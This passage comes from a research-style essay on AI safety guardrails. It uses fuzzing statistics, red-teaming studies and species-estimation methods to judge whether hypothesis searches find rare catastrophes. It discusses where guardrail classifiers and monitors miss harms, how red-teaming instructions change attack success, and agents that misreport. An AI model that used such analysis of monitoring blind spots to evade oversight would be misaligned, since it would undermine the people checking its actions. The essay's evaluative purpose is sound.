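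If a company wants a model to follow its rules, it is a defect for the model to object when no rule applies. For a guardrail facing an unforeseen harm, this might be an advantage, because the model may be using a broader idea of harm from its training. But that idea is hard to rely on. When Li and colleagues deleted the whole list of rules, the models called almost everything safe and their F1 scores fell below 6. Changing the order of the rules reduced DynaGuard's accuracy from 82 to 74 per cent, although the order does not affect their meaning.

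### Broad and precise wording

A written definition should probably be broad if it has to cover harms that nobody has foreseen, but a broad definition may give the search too little direction. The best evidence on this comes from *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026), which reviewed 228 earlier red-teaming efforts, 38 manual and 190 automated, and found that their instructions varied in thirteen ways. Some instructions never stated what would count as harmful, while others listed many categories with criteria for each.

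Feffer and colleagues then varied the instructions in a simulation. They took five real sets of instructions, from organisations such as Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, and rewrote each for three domains of harm at three levels of specificity, which made 45 sets. The least specific version named only the domain, the next named part of it, and the most specific added one particular harm. An automated tester used each set to test five language models, which produced 20,812 valid trials. Another model judged whether each trial had drawn out a harmful response that someone could act on. The table gives the share of trials that succeeded.

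| Domain of harm | Low specificity | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | 0.192 | 0.189 | 0.153 |
| Physical | 0.146 | 0.131 | 0.125 |
| Psychological | 0.207 | 0.160 | 0.227 |
| All three | 0.183 | 0.161 | 0.173 |

Broad instructions did slightly better overall than precise ones. For physical harm and harm to autonomy, the success rate fell as the instructions became more specific. The overall rate recovered at high specificity only because of psychological harm. Defining harm broadly therefore need not make a search less productive, although the best wording may depend on the kind of harm.

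Instructions that defined harm explicitly had a success rate of 0.151, compared with 0.187 for those that did not. This result is weaker because Feffer and colleagues did not add or remove definitions themselves. Each of the five original sets either contained definitions or did not, so any other difference between the sets could explain the gap. The effect was also barely statistically significant (p = 0.042). Instructions with worked examples had a higher success rate than those without (0.217 compared with 0.144), but other differences between the sets could explain that gap too.

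Refusals may explain part of both patterns. Feffer and colleagues suggest that a formal definition of harm may make a model more likely to refuse. On one well-defended model, the success rate for physical harm was 0.139 when the instructions named only the domain, and about 0.05 when they were more specific. A guardrail that searches through hypotheses has no target model to refuse it, so definitions might not have this disadvantage there. But the network that writes the hypotheses might still refuse to describe certain dangers.

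Feffer and colleagues conclude that the coverage of a red-teaming exercise is largely a design decision, and that an exercise cannot rule out harms that its instructions never named. This is close to the objection to directed search. But their experiment counted successes within a named domain. It did not measure how often testers came across a kind of harm that nobody had named, so it cannot show whether broad instructions would reveal the monopoly.

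### Keeping several readings

Even a broad definition of harm needs a definite meaning before a guardrail can use it to score a hypothesis. Bengio and colleagues propose spreading probability over several interpretations, which protects the system from committing to an incorrect one.

Suppose the predicate for the microbe is "serious and lasting harm to many people". The guardrail assigns probability 0.6 to a reading that includes only death and injury from the microbe itself. A looser reading, with probability 0.3, adds hunger and ruined livelihoods. The loosest, with probability 0.1, adds losing control over something people need to live.

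| Reading | Probability | Poison | Ruined harvests | Monopoly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death and injury | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0 |
| Also hunger and ruin | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Also loss of control over necessities | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Weighted harm score | | 0.9 | 0.33 | 0.09 |

The monopoly now has a harm score of 0.09, even though the guardrail assigns a probability below one half to the reading that covers it. If every other hypothesis still scores 0.0001, the average score is about 0.0049, and the monopoly makes up 3.7 per cent of the draws conditioned on harm. A search of 200 such draws would miss it in fewer than one run in a thousand, whereas the search with the old predicate missed it every time.

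Finding the monopoly does not mean the guardrail will block the microbe. Suppose trials rule out both poison and ruined harvests. The monopoly then adds only 0.002 × 0.09 = 0.00018 to the average. The total is about 0.0003, so a guardrail with a threshold of 0.001 approves the release. A reading with a low probability can therefore bring a hypothesis to light but add too little to the average to stop the action.

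The guardrail could instead use the most alarming reading. The monopoly would then add 0.0018, enough to block the release at that threshold. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), which sets out the plan for Scientist AI, suggests something similar: if some readings of a policy imply harm, the guardrail can point towards the safest option. But almost any useful action is harmful under some reading. A better crop takes sales from farmers who grow the old one, and under a strained reading that might count as lasting harm to many people. Designers could ignore readings below a minimum probability, but a minimum of 0.15 would also remove the only reading that covers the monopoly.

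The probabilities of the readings also have to be based on evidence. In LawZero's design, according to Bengio and colleagues, the meaning of a statement has to be anchored in the wider pattern of evidence and not in its surface wording alone. That evidence would include how people have used words such as "harm", which may be little help in recognising a harm without precedent. English speakers once used "pollution" mainly for things like smoke and sewage, and now also use it for light and noise, but they extended the word after light and noise had begun to bother them. A guardrail would have to extend "harm" to a new kind of harm before it occurred.

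A definition might recognise a new kind of harm if the hypothesis also describes a familiar one. "One firm controls the world's food" satisfies only the loosest of the three readings, but "one firm controls the world's food and raises prices until millions go hungry" satisfies two. However, the longer hypothesis has a lower prior, and a search that favours short, partial stories may stop before it adds the hunger.

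The charge is therefore weakest against a broad sentence with several readings. Such a sentence can direct a search to a harm its author did not have in mind, as long as a reading with noticeable probability covers that harm. None of the classifiers tested above keeps separate readings, so their scores do not show how well this would work. If no reading covers a harm, a directed search can find it only by accident, and a person would have to recognise it among hypotheses the system generated for other reasons.

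## Does wide exploration reach rare catastrophes in time?

A person may recognise a harm that no reading of the definition covers, but only if the search generates it before the guardrail has to decide. Nobody knows how long that takes when searching hypotheses about the world, because nobody has a list of the true catastrophes to check a search against. Software engineers do have lists of real bugs. They can also confirm a bug by running the program again, and they have compared broad and directed searches on the same programs.

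### Two ways to look for a crash

Fuzzing tests a program by running it on huge numbers of altered inputs and watching for crashes. A coverage-guided fuzzer begins with a few ordinary inputs, such as image files for a program that displays images. It picks one, changes part of it at random and runs the program on the result. If the run passes through code that no earlier input had reached, the fuzzer keeps the new input to alter again later. This is much like novelty search with locations in the code as the descriptor, and nobody has to guess where the bugs are. Böhme and Falk (2020), in *Fuzzing*, report that Google had fuzzed software on more than 25,000 machines since December 2016, and had found about 16,000 bugs in its Chrome browser and 11,000 in other projects.

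A directed fuzzer tries to reach a location that the tester has chosen, perhaps because the code there has just changed. It measures how many steps each part of the program is from the target, then spends more of its effort on inputs whose runs came close. In *SoK*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2020) give the usual argument for this approach, that a fuzzer which treats all code alike spends most of its time on harmless code. One study found vulnerabilities in only 3 per cent of the Firefox browser's source files. The case for searching toward harm uses the same reasoning.

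A directed fuzzer starts with the place where a program is expected to fail and looks for an input that makes it fail there, much as a search toward harm starts with an outcome and looks for a way the world could produce it. A directed fuzzer still needs to explore first, because it cannot improve on inputs that get nowhere near the target. AFLGo, which introduced this kind of directed fuzzing in 2017, spends the first 20 hours of a 24-hour run exploring and the last 4 closing in on the target.

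### Time to a known bug

Much of the published evidence for directed fuzzers comes from comparing them with one another. *AFLGopher* (2025) predicts which branches of a program an input can feasibly take, and it reached its targets and exposed bugs sooner than other directed fuzzers did. In its best-known success, AFLGo reproduced Heartbleed, a notorious flaw in encryption software, in 20 minutes, while an older directed tool failed to do so in 24 hours. The older tool was slow because it analysed the program's logic in detail instead of trying inputs quickly.

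In *LIBAFLGO*, Geretto, Jemmett and colleagues (2025) rebuilt three directed methods on top of LibAFL, a modern undirected fuzzer, so that the methods differed only in how they steered the search. They tested the fuzzers on a benchmark that puts old, real bugs back into current versions of widely used programs. Each fuzzer had 16 runs of 24 hours on each of 40 pairs of a bug and a test program, and the measured time included preparing the program for a new target.

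AFLGo's method was significantly faster than the undirected fuzzer in one case and significantly slower in six. In three of the six, both found the bug so quickly that AFLGo's slightly longer preparation decided the result. In others, direction slowed the search. One bug in a sound library took a median of 25 minutes to find without direction and 2.5 hours with it, and Geretto and colleagues think AFLGo's rules of thumb were misdirecting the fuzzer. But for one bug in an encryption library, direction cut the median from 9.9 hours to 2.1.

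Guardrails struggle most with rare dangers, so the bugs that are hardest to trigger are the most relevant. In ten of the 40 cases, the undirected fuzzer triggered the bug in at most half of its runs. In three of those ten, no fuzzer triggered the bug. For the other seven, the table shows how many of each method's 16 runs triggered the bug. Hawkeye and DAFL are directed methods that analyse the program more thoroughly than AFLGo does.

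| Bug | Undirected | AFLGo | Hawkeye | DAFL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDF reader, first bug | 8 | 8 | 9 | 16 |
| PDF reader, second bug | 2 | 1 | 7 | 0 |
| Sound library | 4 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Database | 2 | 7 | 1 | 0 |
| Encryption library | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Image library, first bug | 7 | 8 | 6 | 0 |
| Image library, second bug | 5 | 8 | 5 | 0 |
| Total out of 112 | 30 | 34 | 28 | 16 |

The undirected fuzzer and AFLGo performed about equally well on these bugs, but only the undirected fuzzer triggered all seven. DAFL had the most extreme results, triggering the first PDF bug in every run, at a median of 14 minutes compared with 20 hours for the undirected fuzzer, but never triggering the other six. A directed search can be much faster if it uses the right measure of closeness, but may find nothing in a full day if the measure is wrong.

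The benchmark favored the undirected fuzzer, though, because Geretto and colleagues kept only bugs whose code it had reached at least once in ten preliminary runs of a week each. This excluded any bug that only a directed fuzzer would have reached in that time. They defend the choice by arguing that direction only changes the order in which a fuzzer tests code, so an undirected fuzzer will eventually reach all of it. That may be true, but a guardrail has to catch dangers before they cause harm, and an undirected search may reach some of them too late.

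### Varied routes to one target

Some bugs appear only if a run passes through another part of the program before it reaches the faulty line. Suppose a line of code copies text into a space that is too small for long texts. Most runs reach the line with a short default text, and nothing happens. The program crashes only if the run has already gone through code that reads a long text from the user. If a fuzzer keeps only inputs that reach new code, and separate runs have already reached both places, it discards an input that comes closer to combining them.

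In *Toward Unbiased Multiple-Target Fuzzing with Path Diversity*, Rong, Wang and colleagues (2023) present AFLRun, a directed fuzzer built to avoid this. For each target, it keeps a separate record of the code covered by runs that reach that target, and it saves any input that reaches the target by a new route or does something new afterwards. They tested it on five bugs that they expected to need such varied paths. Without the separate records, the fuzzer ran out of time on three of the bugs. With the records, it triggered those three in 11.3 hours, 6.9 hours and 33 minutes. The records also cut the times for the other two from 13.1 hours to 19 minutes and from 3.5 hours to 34 minutes.

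Rong and colleagues chose these bugs to suit the method, so the results show that variety can be decisive but not how often it is. On the benchmark that Geretto and colleagues later used, most bugs are simple and the records made no significant difference. AFLRun still triggered 38 per cent more bugs there than the undirected fuzzer AFL++ and 20 per cent more than AFLGo. Most of that gain must therefore have come from its other innovation, which divides effort fairly among targets so that the hard ones also receive some.

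On the benchmark, AFLRun also had the true locations of the bugs. Testers looking for unknown bugs have only suspicions, many of them wrong. When Rong and colleagues added false targets, taken at random from the warnings of an automatic code checker, the two slowest bugs took 15.0 and 10.4 hours to find instead of 11.3 and 6.9. A broad definition of harm would likewise add false targets, and on this evidence the delay might be tolerable. AFLRun also targeted recently changed or suspicious-looking code in programs that others had already fuzzed heavily, and found 29 unknown vulnerabilities.

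A guardrail could copy the idea by keeping a separate archive for each kind of harm and rewarding hypotheses that reach that harm by a new mechanism. The archive for mass death could then hold poisoned food, a disease that the microbe helps to spread, and failed harvests. But AFLRun varies only the routes to its targets. If "one firm controls the world's food" is not among the targets, the guardrail would not reward a new hypothesis that ends there.

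### The rising price of new discoveries

A system that has not found a danger can always search for longer. Böhme and Falk studied the benefit of more searching, using over four years of processor time on nearly 300 programs. They recorded when each discovery was made and calculated how those times would change if the fuzzer could try inputs two, four or hundreds of times as fast.

Adding machines helps a fuzzer find the same bugs much sooner, but it helps far less with finding new ones. With 512 machines instead of one, a fuzzer would need less than a minute to reproduce crashes that had taken nearly six hours. Each doubling of the number of machines added roughly the same number of new bugs, so if one doubling finds one more bug, finding ten more requires 1,024 times as many machines. These estimates assume that the machines coordinate perfectly, so in practice both tasks would take more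 machines.

Böhme and Falk explain the pattern with a simple model, in which every input is an independent draw and a draw reveals a bug of kind i with probability pᵢ. The expected number of kinds found after n draws is

S(n) = [1 − (1 − p₁)ⁿ] + [1 − (1 − p₂)ⁿ] + …

with one term for each kind. The common kinds turn up early, and the ones that remain are rarer and take longer. The same arithmetic applies to a guardrail that draws hypotheses. The poison hypothesis needed about 750 draws for a 0.95 chance of turning up, so a danger with a tenth of its probability needs about 7,500, and one with a hundredth needs about 75,000. If there is one danger at each of these levels, each new find costs ten times as much as the one before.

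The exponential growth in search effort is an empirical pattern, not a theorem about all searches. It depends on rare kinds having a wide range of probabilities, and some programs did not follow it. For the network analyser Wireshark, 64 machines covered no more code in 45 minutes than 8 did. For a library that reads XML files, coverage grew slowly at first and then much faster, which became clear only when Böhme and Falk ran the fuzzer for three months. A search can therefore find little for a long time just before it reaches something new.

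The pattern also assumes that the search method stays the same. *Tumbling Down the Rabbit Hole* (Wu, Xiang and colleagues, 2024) presents a better method, a fuzzer called CDFuzz. A program may continue only if four bytes of its input have one exact value, which a random change to those bytes produces about once in 4.3 billion attempts. CDFuzz looks at the code each input has passed through, collects the exact values the program checks for, and tries inserting them into the input. Over 24 hours on 21 programs, it covered 16 per cent more code than the best rival fuzzer. It also exposed 37 previously unknown bugs, only 7 of which the other fuzzers in the test found.

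CDFuzz is still a broad search, since it has no target. It reaches rare places because it takes its material from the program instead of relying on chance. The equivalent for hypotheses might be to take mechanisms from the literature on soil science, trade or law and insert them into the system's existing hypotheses. A change of this sort can help as much as doubling the number of draws many times. Conditioning on harm multiplied the share of the poison hypothesis by 241, which is about as much help as eight doublings, though it did not help with the monopoly hypothesis.

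### When dividing the space helps

Broad exploration often works by dividing the possibilities into groups and trying some from each. It seems obvious that this should beat drawing at random, but it doesn't always. In 1991, the computer scientists Elaine Weyuker and Bingchiang Jeng worked out when it does. Let θ be the share of all inputs that make a program fail. With n random tests, the probability of at least one failure is

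1 − (1 − θ)ⁿ

If a tester divides the inputs into k groups, with failing shares θ₁ to θₖ, and runs n₁ to nₖ tests in them, the probability is

1 − (1 − θ₁)^n₁ × (1 − θ₂)^n₂ × … × (1 − θₖ)^nₖ

When all the groups are the same size and get the same number of tests, dividing is never worse than testing at random, because a geometric mean is never larger than the ordinary mean of the same numbers. The two methods are equally good if every group has the same share of failures, and dividing does better the more the failures are concentrated in a few groups. If a group contains only failures, a single test in it is enough to find one. If the groups differ in size, dividing can do much worse than testing at random.

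The size of a group of hypotheses is its share of the posterior. Suppose a guardrail sorts its hypotheses about the microbe into five groups, by what the microbe affects first, and makes 40 draws from each. The poison hypothesis belongs to the group in which the microbe affects people first.

| Posterior share of the group about people | Chance that one draw from it finds poison | Poison missed after 40 draws from it |
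|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.0044 | 0.84 |
| 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.45 |
| 0.02 | 0.2 | 0.0001 |

Dividing the hypotheses into five equal groups hardly improves on 200 ordinary draws, since both methods miss the poison about 45 per cent of the time. If the group about people is small, the search is almost certain to find the poison, but if that group contains nearly everything, the search wastes 160 of its draws on the other groups. A designer who doesn't yet know which hypotheses are dangerous can't tell which case applies, but can at least measure the groups and split up the largest.

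### The likeliest crash, again and again

Engineers first used adaptive stress testing on collision-avoidance systems for aircraft, and later on self-driving cars. The tester defines a failure, such as hitting a pedestrian. In a simulator, a learning algorithm controls everything around the car that could plausibly vary, such as how the pedestrian walks and how noisy the sensors are. It earns reward for causing the failure and loses reward for each unlikely event it uses, so it learns to find the most probable route to a collision. This is close to the search Bengio proposed in 2024.

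Because the method looks for the most probable failures, it can return many versions of one accident before it finds a different, rarer one. Suppose a pedestrian can step out late in a thousand slightly different ways, each with a probability of 0.00001, while a sensor fault that hides a cyclist has a probability of 0.000001. All thousand versions of the first accident rank above the second. Anthony Corso and colleagues reported in 2019 that adaptive stress testing tended to rediscover the same types of failure, and that it favoured accidents the car could not have avoided. They added a reward for scenarios unlike those already found, and another for scenarios in which the car behaved improperly. The search then covered a larger and more varied part of the possible failures.

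The improvement came from someone who saw what was wrong with the first results. A guardrail's designers might need to do the same, for example if a search for mass deaths kept returning the same toxin under new names. Excluding each result already found would help only if the system also excluded near-copies, which again requires a measure of similarity.

### A named harm that stayed uncovered

Searches that use language models repeat themselves too, as Casper and colleagues found in their red-teaming experiment. More recently, Gu, Gao and colleagues (2026) deliberately tried to fill gaps in coverage in *STEPSAFE*. They trained a guardrail that checks each step an AI agent proposes and decides whether to let it continue, ask a question or stop it. They sorted violations by 10 kinds of harm, 12 kinds of broken safety rule, 10 kinds of agent error and 8 sources of pressure to do wrong.

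Existing records contained few examples of some categories, so Gu and colleagues had a language model write more. It produced 512 unsafe cases, each paired with a safe version that differed in one detail. Of the unsafe cases, 328 targeted the guardrail's mistakes and 184 targeted categories with few examples. This method combines both kinds of search, since it takes its targets from a stated list of harms and errors but writes cases to fill gaps in the data.

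Coverage became much better for some kinds of failure. Among the unsafe cases in the training data, the share in which the agent misreported something grew 7.9 times, and the share in which it lost track of the current situation grew 3.6 times. The share with mishandled responses to incidents grew 3.2 times, and the share with unfair treatment doubled. But environmental harm, which the list defined as ecological damage, remained "essentially uncovered", as did cases in which the agent's governing rules were faulty.

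The definition listed environmental harm, so the shortage of examples may come from the material the model used to write its cases. The cases covered twelve fields, including finance, healthcare, cybersecurity and public services, but not farming, energy or conservation. An office assistant that sends emails has few chances to cause environmental harm. If this explanation is right, a search can include a harm in its definition and still hardly ever produce an example, because none of its starting situations lead to that harm.

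The microbe's ruined harvests would fall into the same empty category. A guardrail with a good definition of ecological damage might miss them because it lacked hypotheses about soil. However, the figures describe training data, and a guardrail may recognise harms that were rare in its training, as some classifiers did in earlier tests. The figures also come from one project with a few hundred new cases, and broader starting material might have filled the gap with little extra effort.

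### From crashes to hypotheses

Broad fuzzing owes much of its success to fast tests. In one of their benchmarks, Böhme and Falk used only programs that could run on more than 1,000 inputs per second, or over 86 million a day. A language model that wrote and scored one hypothesis per second would manage 86,400 a day. If one attempt in a million reveals a given danger, the fuzzer would find it about 86 times in a day, while the language model would have only an 8 per cent chance of finding it at all. The undirected fuzzer's good results against directed ones are therefore little guide to how well a search limited to 200 hypotheses, or even 200,000, would work.

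Directing a search takes extra time, but this may matter less for hypotheses than for fuzzing. Preparing one database program for Hawkeye took over two hours, although the undirected fuzzer triggered one of the program's bugs in three minutes. Elaborate guidance has to save a great many attempts to be worthwhile when each attempt is quick, but even slow guidance can be worthwhile when each attempt requires a large model to write and assess a paragraph. Geretto and colleagues saw a sign of this in fuzzing, where heavy preparation was worthwhile mainly on programs that were quick to prepare, and once on a bug that otherwise took many hours to find.

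A fuzzer can also record exactly which parts of a program an input has reached, and the program's structure shows roughly how far away a target is. There is no comparable information for hypotheses about the world. Since AFLGo's search went astray even with this information, a search toward harm will probably go astray more often.

Most importantly, a crash is easy to notice because the program stops, and anyone can run the same input again. But it can be hard to tell which bug caused the crash. In *Evaluating Directed Fuzzers*, Kim, Choi and colleagues (2024) used 30 years of processor time to test five directed fuzzers on 12 bugs. They found that small changes in the rules for matching a crash to a bug could substantially alter a fuzzer's measured speed. Of 14 earlier papers, only 5 described their rules well enough for others to repeat the work.

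Nobody can rerun the world to test a hypothesis that a microbe will ruin harvests in ten years, so a search has to rely on people and predicates to determine whether the hypothesis is plausible and whether its outcome is a catastrophe. A broad search can produce such hypotheses much faster than anyone can judge them, so judging may limit its speed. Success on a list of known bugs is also weaker evidence about dangers that everyone has missed so far, because somebody managed to find every bug on the list.

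A more encouraging result from fuzzing is that finding a known bug again takes little computation. Testers also save useful inputs so that the next search can start from them. When Böhme and Falk tried the saved inputs that came with Google's test programs, many sets were so thorough that a new search soon stopped finding anything, and the researchers had to delete them to have something to measure. A guardrail could draw on an archive from months of exploration, including the dangers that people had picked out of it, and check each new action against that archive in seconds. That would be fast enough for any danger the new microbe shares with earlier ones. But the search for a danger peculiar to this microbe can begin only when somebody proposes the release, and it must finish before the decision has to be made.

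## Can the number of unfound kinds of catastrophe be estimated?

Designers who cannot estimate what a search has missed have no principled way to decide when to stop it. Ecologists have made such estimates since the 1940s, when Alexander Corbet, who had trapped butterflies in Malaya for two years, wondered how many new species he would find in another two. *The Statistical Compass* (2026) recounts how he, Ronald Fisher and C. B. Williams found evidence of the missing species in the rare catches. If many species in a collection have turned up only once, others have probably not turned up at all, whereas few are probably missing if nearly every species has turned up dozens of times.

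### Counting the kinds that appeared once

Suppose a search draws 1,000 hypotheses independently and finds 12 kinds of catastrophe among them. Four kinds appear once, two appear twice and the other six more often. The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next draw reveals a new kind is

kinds that appeared once ÷ draws = 4 ÷ 1,000 = 0.4 per cent

Alan Turing devised the method while breaking German ciphers in the Second World War, and his assistant I. J. Good later published it. The method works because independent draws are equally likely to come in any order. If the 1,000 draws were shuffled, the last one would be a new kind only if no other draw were of that kind, which is true of four of the 1,000. The actual last draw therefore had a four in 1,000 chance of being new, and the chance for the next draw is almost the same.

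If the draws come from the exact posterior, an averaging guardrail can add this figure, 0.004, to its estimate, treating every unfound kind as certain to cause harm. It might then still approve the action at a threshold of 0.01, but it could not approve it at 0.001.

Small samples can make the estimate misleadingly low. In the microbe example, about one run in six misses all three dangers in 200 draws, so the estimate is zero even though the dangers have a combined posterior of 0.009. It is safer to conclude from 200 harmless draws, with 95 per cent confidence, that the dangerous share is at most 1.5 per cent. Lowering that limit to 0.1 per cent takes about 3,000 harmless draws.

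### From a missing share to a number of kinds

The missing 0.4 per cent could consist of four kinds with a probability of 0.1 per cent each, or of 4,000 kinds with a thousandth of that. The statistician Anne Chao therefore proposed estimating only a lower bound on the number of kinds. Her formula, known as Chao1, is approximately

kinds found + (kinds that appeared once)² ÷ (2 × kinds that appeared twice)

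In the example this gives 12 + 16 ÷ 4 = 16, so at least four kinds are probably missing.

The formula is exact, on average, if all the rare kinds are equally likely. Let λ be the expected number of times each of them appears in 1,000 draws. The number of kinds that appear twice should then be λ/2 times the number that appear once, and the number that appear once should be λ times the number that never appear. Here two kinds appeared twice and four appeared once, so λ is 1, and about four kinds should never have appeared. If some rare kinds are much rarer than others, the true number is higher, because the rarest kinds almost never appear in the draws.

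The chance of a new find is much easier to estimate than the number of kinds left to find. With so few rare finds, a single draw can greatly change the estimated number. If one of the kinds that appeared twice had appeared only once, Chao1 would give about 24 kinds instead of 16, while the Good–Turing estimate of the chance of a new find would rise only from 0.4 to 0.5 per cent.

Capture–recapture starts from two separate searches. Ecologists use it to count animals by marking those they catch, releasing them, and seeing how many of a later catch have marks. Suppose one search finds 10 kinds of catastrophe, another finds 8, and 5 are in both lists. The second search found half of the first one's kinds, so it presumably finds about half of everything, and its 8 kinds are half of 16. The general formula is 10 × 8 ÷ 5. The two searches found 13 kinds between them, which leaves three. (Chao1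 also gave 16, but only because both examples are invented.)

### The risk that remains after finding nothing

Software testers have the same difficulty when a fuzzer runs for a week without a crash. Böhme (2018), in *STADS*, treated each input the fuzzer tries as a trapped animal and each path through the program as a species. His example was a library that reads JPEG images.

| | After 12 hours | After 24 hours |
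|---|---|---|
| Inputs tried | 63.6 million | 124.8 million |
| Paths that appeared once | 447 | 95 |
| Paths that appeared twice | 70 | 42 |
| Chance that the next input takes a new path | 7 in a million | 0.8 in a million |
| Estimated share of reachable paths found | 78% | 98% |
| Crashes | 0 | 0 |

In this scheme, the first input to crash the program would count as a new kind. The chance that the next input causes a crash is therefore no higher than the chance that it belongs to any new kind. After a day, that chance was about 1 in 1.3 million. Designers of a guardrail could do the same by sorting harmless hypotheses into kinds as well. The harmless kinds that appeared only once would then keep the estimate above zero in runs that found no catastrophe.

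The Good–Turing estimate is usually a loose upper bound on the rate of new bugs, because most new behaviour is harmless. In *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, Lee and Böhme (2025) compared the estimate with the actual rate in four programs and found that it was, on average, between about 120 and 3,600 times too high.

Part of the excess arises because one input can reach many new pieces of code, and the usual method counts each piece separately. Lee and Böhme instead count the inputs that reached at least one piece of code no other input reached. After 24 hours on a font library, 425 pieces of code had each been reached by only one input, but just 59 inputs had reached them all. The fuzzer then tried as many inputs as it had in those 24 hours, and 58 of the new inputs reached code that had not been reached in the first day. Across eight programs, this method's median error was one-fifth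 of Good–Turing's, and its bound on the rate of new bugs was about 40 to 350 times too high. A hypothesis in which the microbe causes famine, riots and a war is likewise a single draw, though it contains three kinds of harm.

### False ceilings

Böhme tested Chao1 on six programs, with ten 100-hour campaigns for each. The estimated number of paths came within 10 per cent of the method's own 100-hour estimate after 12 hours for four programs and after 48 hours for the other two. This shows that the estimates stabilised, but not that they were correct. For a library that reads XML files, the 48-hour estimate implied a total of about 9,900 paths, but after 800 hours the fuzzer had found 10,846 on average.

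*Reachable Coverage* (Liyanage, Böhme and colleagues, 2023) compared seven such estimators. On five small programs whose totals the researchers could establish, six of the seven overestimated by at most 15 per cent on average after an initial period. Nobody knew the totals for six real programs, so the researchers compared earlier estimates with what the fuzzer later found. The table gives averages over 30 campaigns, counted in basic blocks, which are short stretches of code without branches.

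| Program | Found after a day | Seven estimates of the total after a day | Found after a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video converter | 15,296 | 15,362 to 17,237 | 22,555 |
| Font library | 6,294 | 6,439 to 7,068 | 7,204 |
| GIF converter | 486 | 486 | 506 |
| Image library | 3,959 | 4,004 to 4,517 | 4,584 |
| JSON reader | 1,113 | 1,113 | 1,124 |
| Binary-file reader | 2,716 | 2,782 to 3,105 | 3,056 |

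For five of the six programs, the fuzzer found more in a week than any of the seven methods had predicted it could ever find. The GIF converter and the JSON reader are the most worrying cases for a guardrail, because all seven methods indicated that nothing was left. Chao's methods give lower bounds, so an estimate that proves too low does not refute them, but a low estimate is a poor reason to stop searching.

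One cause is that fuzzers learn, but Liyanage and colleagues showed that it is not the only one. They treated the code found in a week as the complete list and simulated random draws from it with fixed probabilities, which removed any effect of learning. The estimates still gave almost no information about the total until the simulation had made about a tenth of the draws needed to find everything. After that, they were accurate to within 3 per cent. An estimate of the total is therefore least reliable when much remains to be found, which is when designers most need it.

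### Searches that learn as they go

Good–Turing assumes the probability of drawing each kind stays fixed. A coverage-guided fuzzer breaks this assumption, because each input it saves makes neighbouring code easier to reach. In Böhme's JPEG campaign, the number of paths found seemed to be levelling off at about 3,000 after nearly six hours. The fuzzer then reached a new region, and by 12 hours it had found 4,944 paths.

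Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021), in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, found that the standard estimators substantially understate the risk in such searches, so a tester who relied on them might stop a campaign orders of magnitude too early. Lee and Böhme tested attempts to correct this on eight programs. A method that counts only what has appeared once since the fuzzer last saved an input gave estimates at least 100 times too low on every program. Two methods that make a separate estimate for each saved input were about 30 and 70 times too high on average. Underestimates are more dangerous because they could lead a guardrail to approve a catastrophe, whereas overestimates waste computing time.

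The bias should fade as discoveries become rare and the fuzzer changes less. Some researchers have proposed trusting the estimates once the number of pieces of code that have appeared twice reaches the number that have appeared once. Attanayake, Liyanage and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Impact of Coverage Feedback on Estimators for Maximum Reachability in Fuzzing*, set out an experiment to test this, using artificial programs whose totals are known. They also warn that the bias may level off or increase again.

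### Draws that favour harm, and draws that avoid repeats

Such an estimate covers only what the search can draw. Böhme compares a fuzzer's limits to those of a net that lets small animals through, or a light trap that attracts only some insects. After 1,000 draws from the faulty network in the microbe example, a Good–Turing estimate could correctly show that the network would hardly ever produce anything new, even though the poison hypothesis was still missing. A missing mode therefore makes the search look more complete.

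Draws conditioned on harm are not a fair sample of the posterior either, but they can be used to estimate how much the unfound kinds add to the average harm score. If 1,000 such draws contained four kinds that appeared once, the unfound kinds would account for about 0.4 per cent of that average. In the microbe example the average is 0.0037, so they would add about 0.000015. This looks far more reassuring than adding 0.004, but the calculation requires an exact sampler and a separate estimate of the average. It also leaves out the monopoly hypothesis, which never appears in such draws.

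Many directed searches do not draw from a fixed distribution, because they improve on earlier hypotheses or set aside those already found. Novelty search can make the estimate too high, whereas a missing mode makes it too low. If the search avoids repeats, nearly every kind appears once, and Good–Turing gives a chance of nearly 100 per cent that the next draw will be new, even when almost every kind has been found. Böhme excludes methods that aim for a new path with every input for this reason. Designers who want a usable estimate could reserve part of the budget for independent draws from a fixed sampler.

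### Two searches with one definition of harm

Capture–recapture does not need a fixed sampler, so it can be applied to a harm-directed search and a broad one, but it assumes that a kind found by one search is no more likely than any other kind to be found by the other. Suppose there are 20 kinds of catastrophe, and each of two searches has an 80 per cent chance of finding each of ten easy kinds but only a 10 per cent chance of finding each of ten hard ones. On average, each search finds nine kinds, 6.5 of which the other also finds. The formula gives 9 × 9 ÷ 6.5, or about 12 kinds, when there are 20. The estimate is too low because both searches tend to find the easy kinds, and a larger overlap lowers the estimate.

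A shared harm predicate is an extreme case of this. If the predicate covers only 16 of 24 kinds, both searches can find the same 16, which gives an estimate of 16. The other eight cannot affect the overlap because neither search counts them. Two searches that use the same network also both miss any modes the network lacks. More agreement would then make the designers more confident without making the guardrail safer.

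Searches that specialise in different harms raise the estimate instead. If one covers mainly disease and the other mainly economic collapse, they might share one kind instead of five, and the formula would give 80. A high estimate could therefore mean that many kinds are missing, or only that the searches cover different ground. The most informative pair would use different networks and different ways of judging results, for example a directed search with an automated predicate and a broad one whose results people assess. Even then, both might miss a danger that nobody has the background to imagine.

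### Who decides what counts as one kind

Someone has to divide catastrophes into kinds, whereas butterflies belong to species before anyone counts them. One reviewer might decide that the four kinds that appeared once in the 1,000 draws are all forms of crop failure. Another might keep those four separate but split poisoning, which appeared 50 times, into 50 kinds because each hypothesis names a different toxin.

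| How reviewers divide the same 1,000 draws | Kinds found | Appeared once | Chance of a new kind | Chao1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original division | 12 | 4 | 0.4% | 16 |
| Four rare kinds merged into one | 9 | 0 | 0% | 9 |
| Poisoning split by toxin | 61 | 54 | 5.4% | About 790 |

None of these divisions is a mistake. A regulator deciding whether to ban a type of microbe might need only the broad category, while a doctor preparing antidotes would need to know the toxin. But designers under pressure to finish could reach a reassuring estimate just by merging the rare finds. To prevent this, they could commit to a division before the search and have someone else sort the results.

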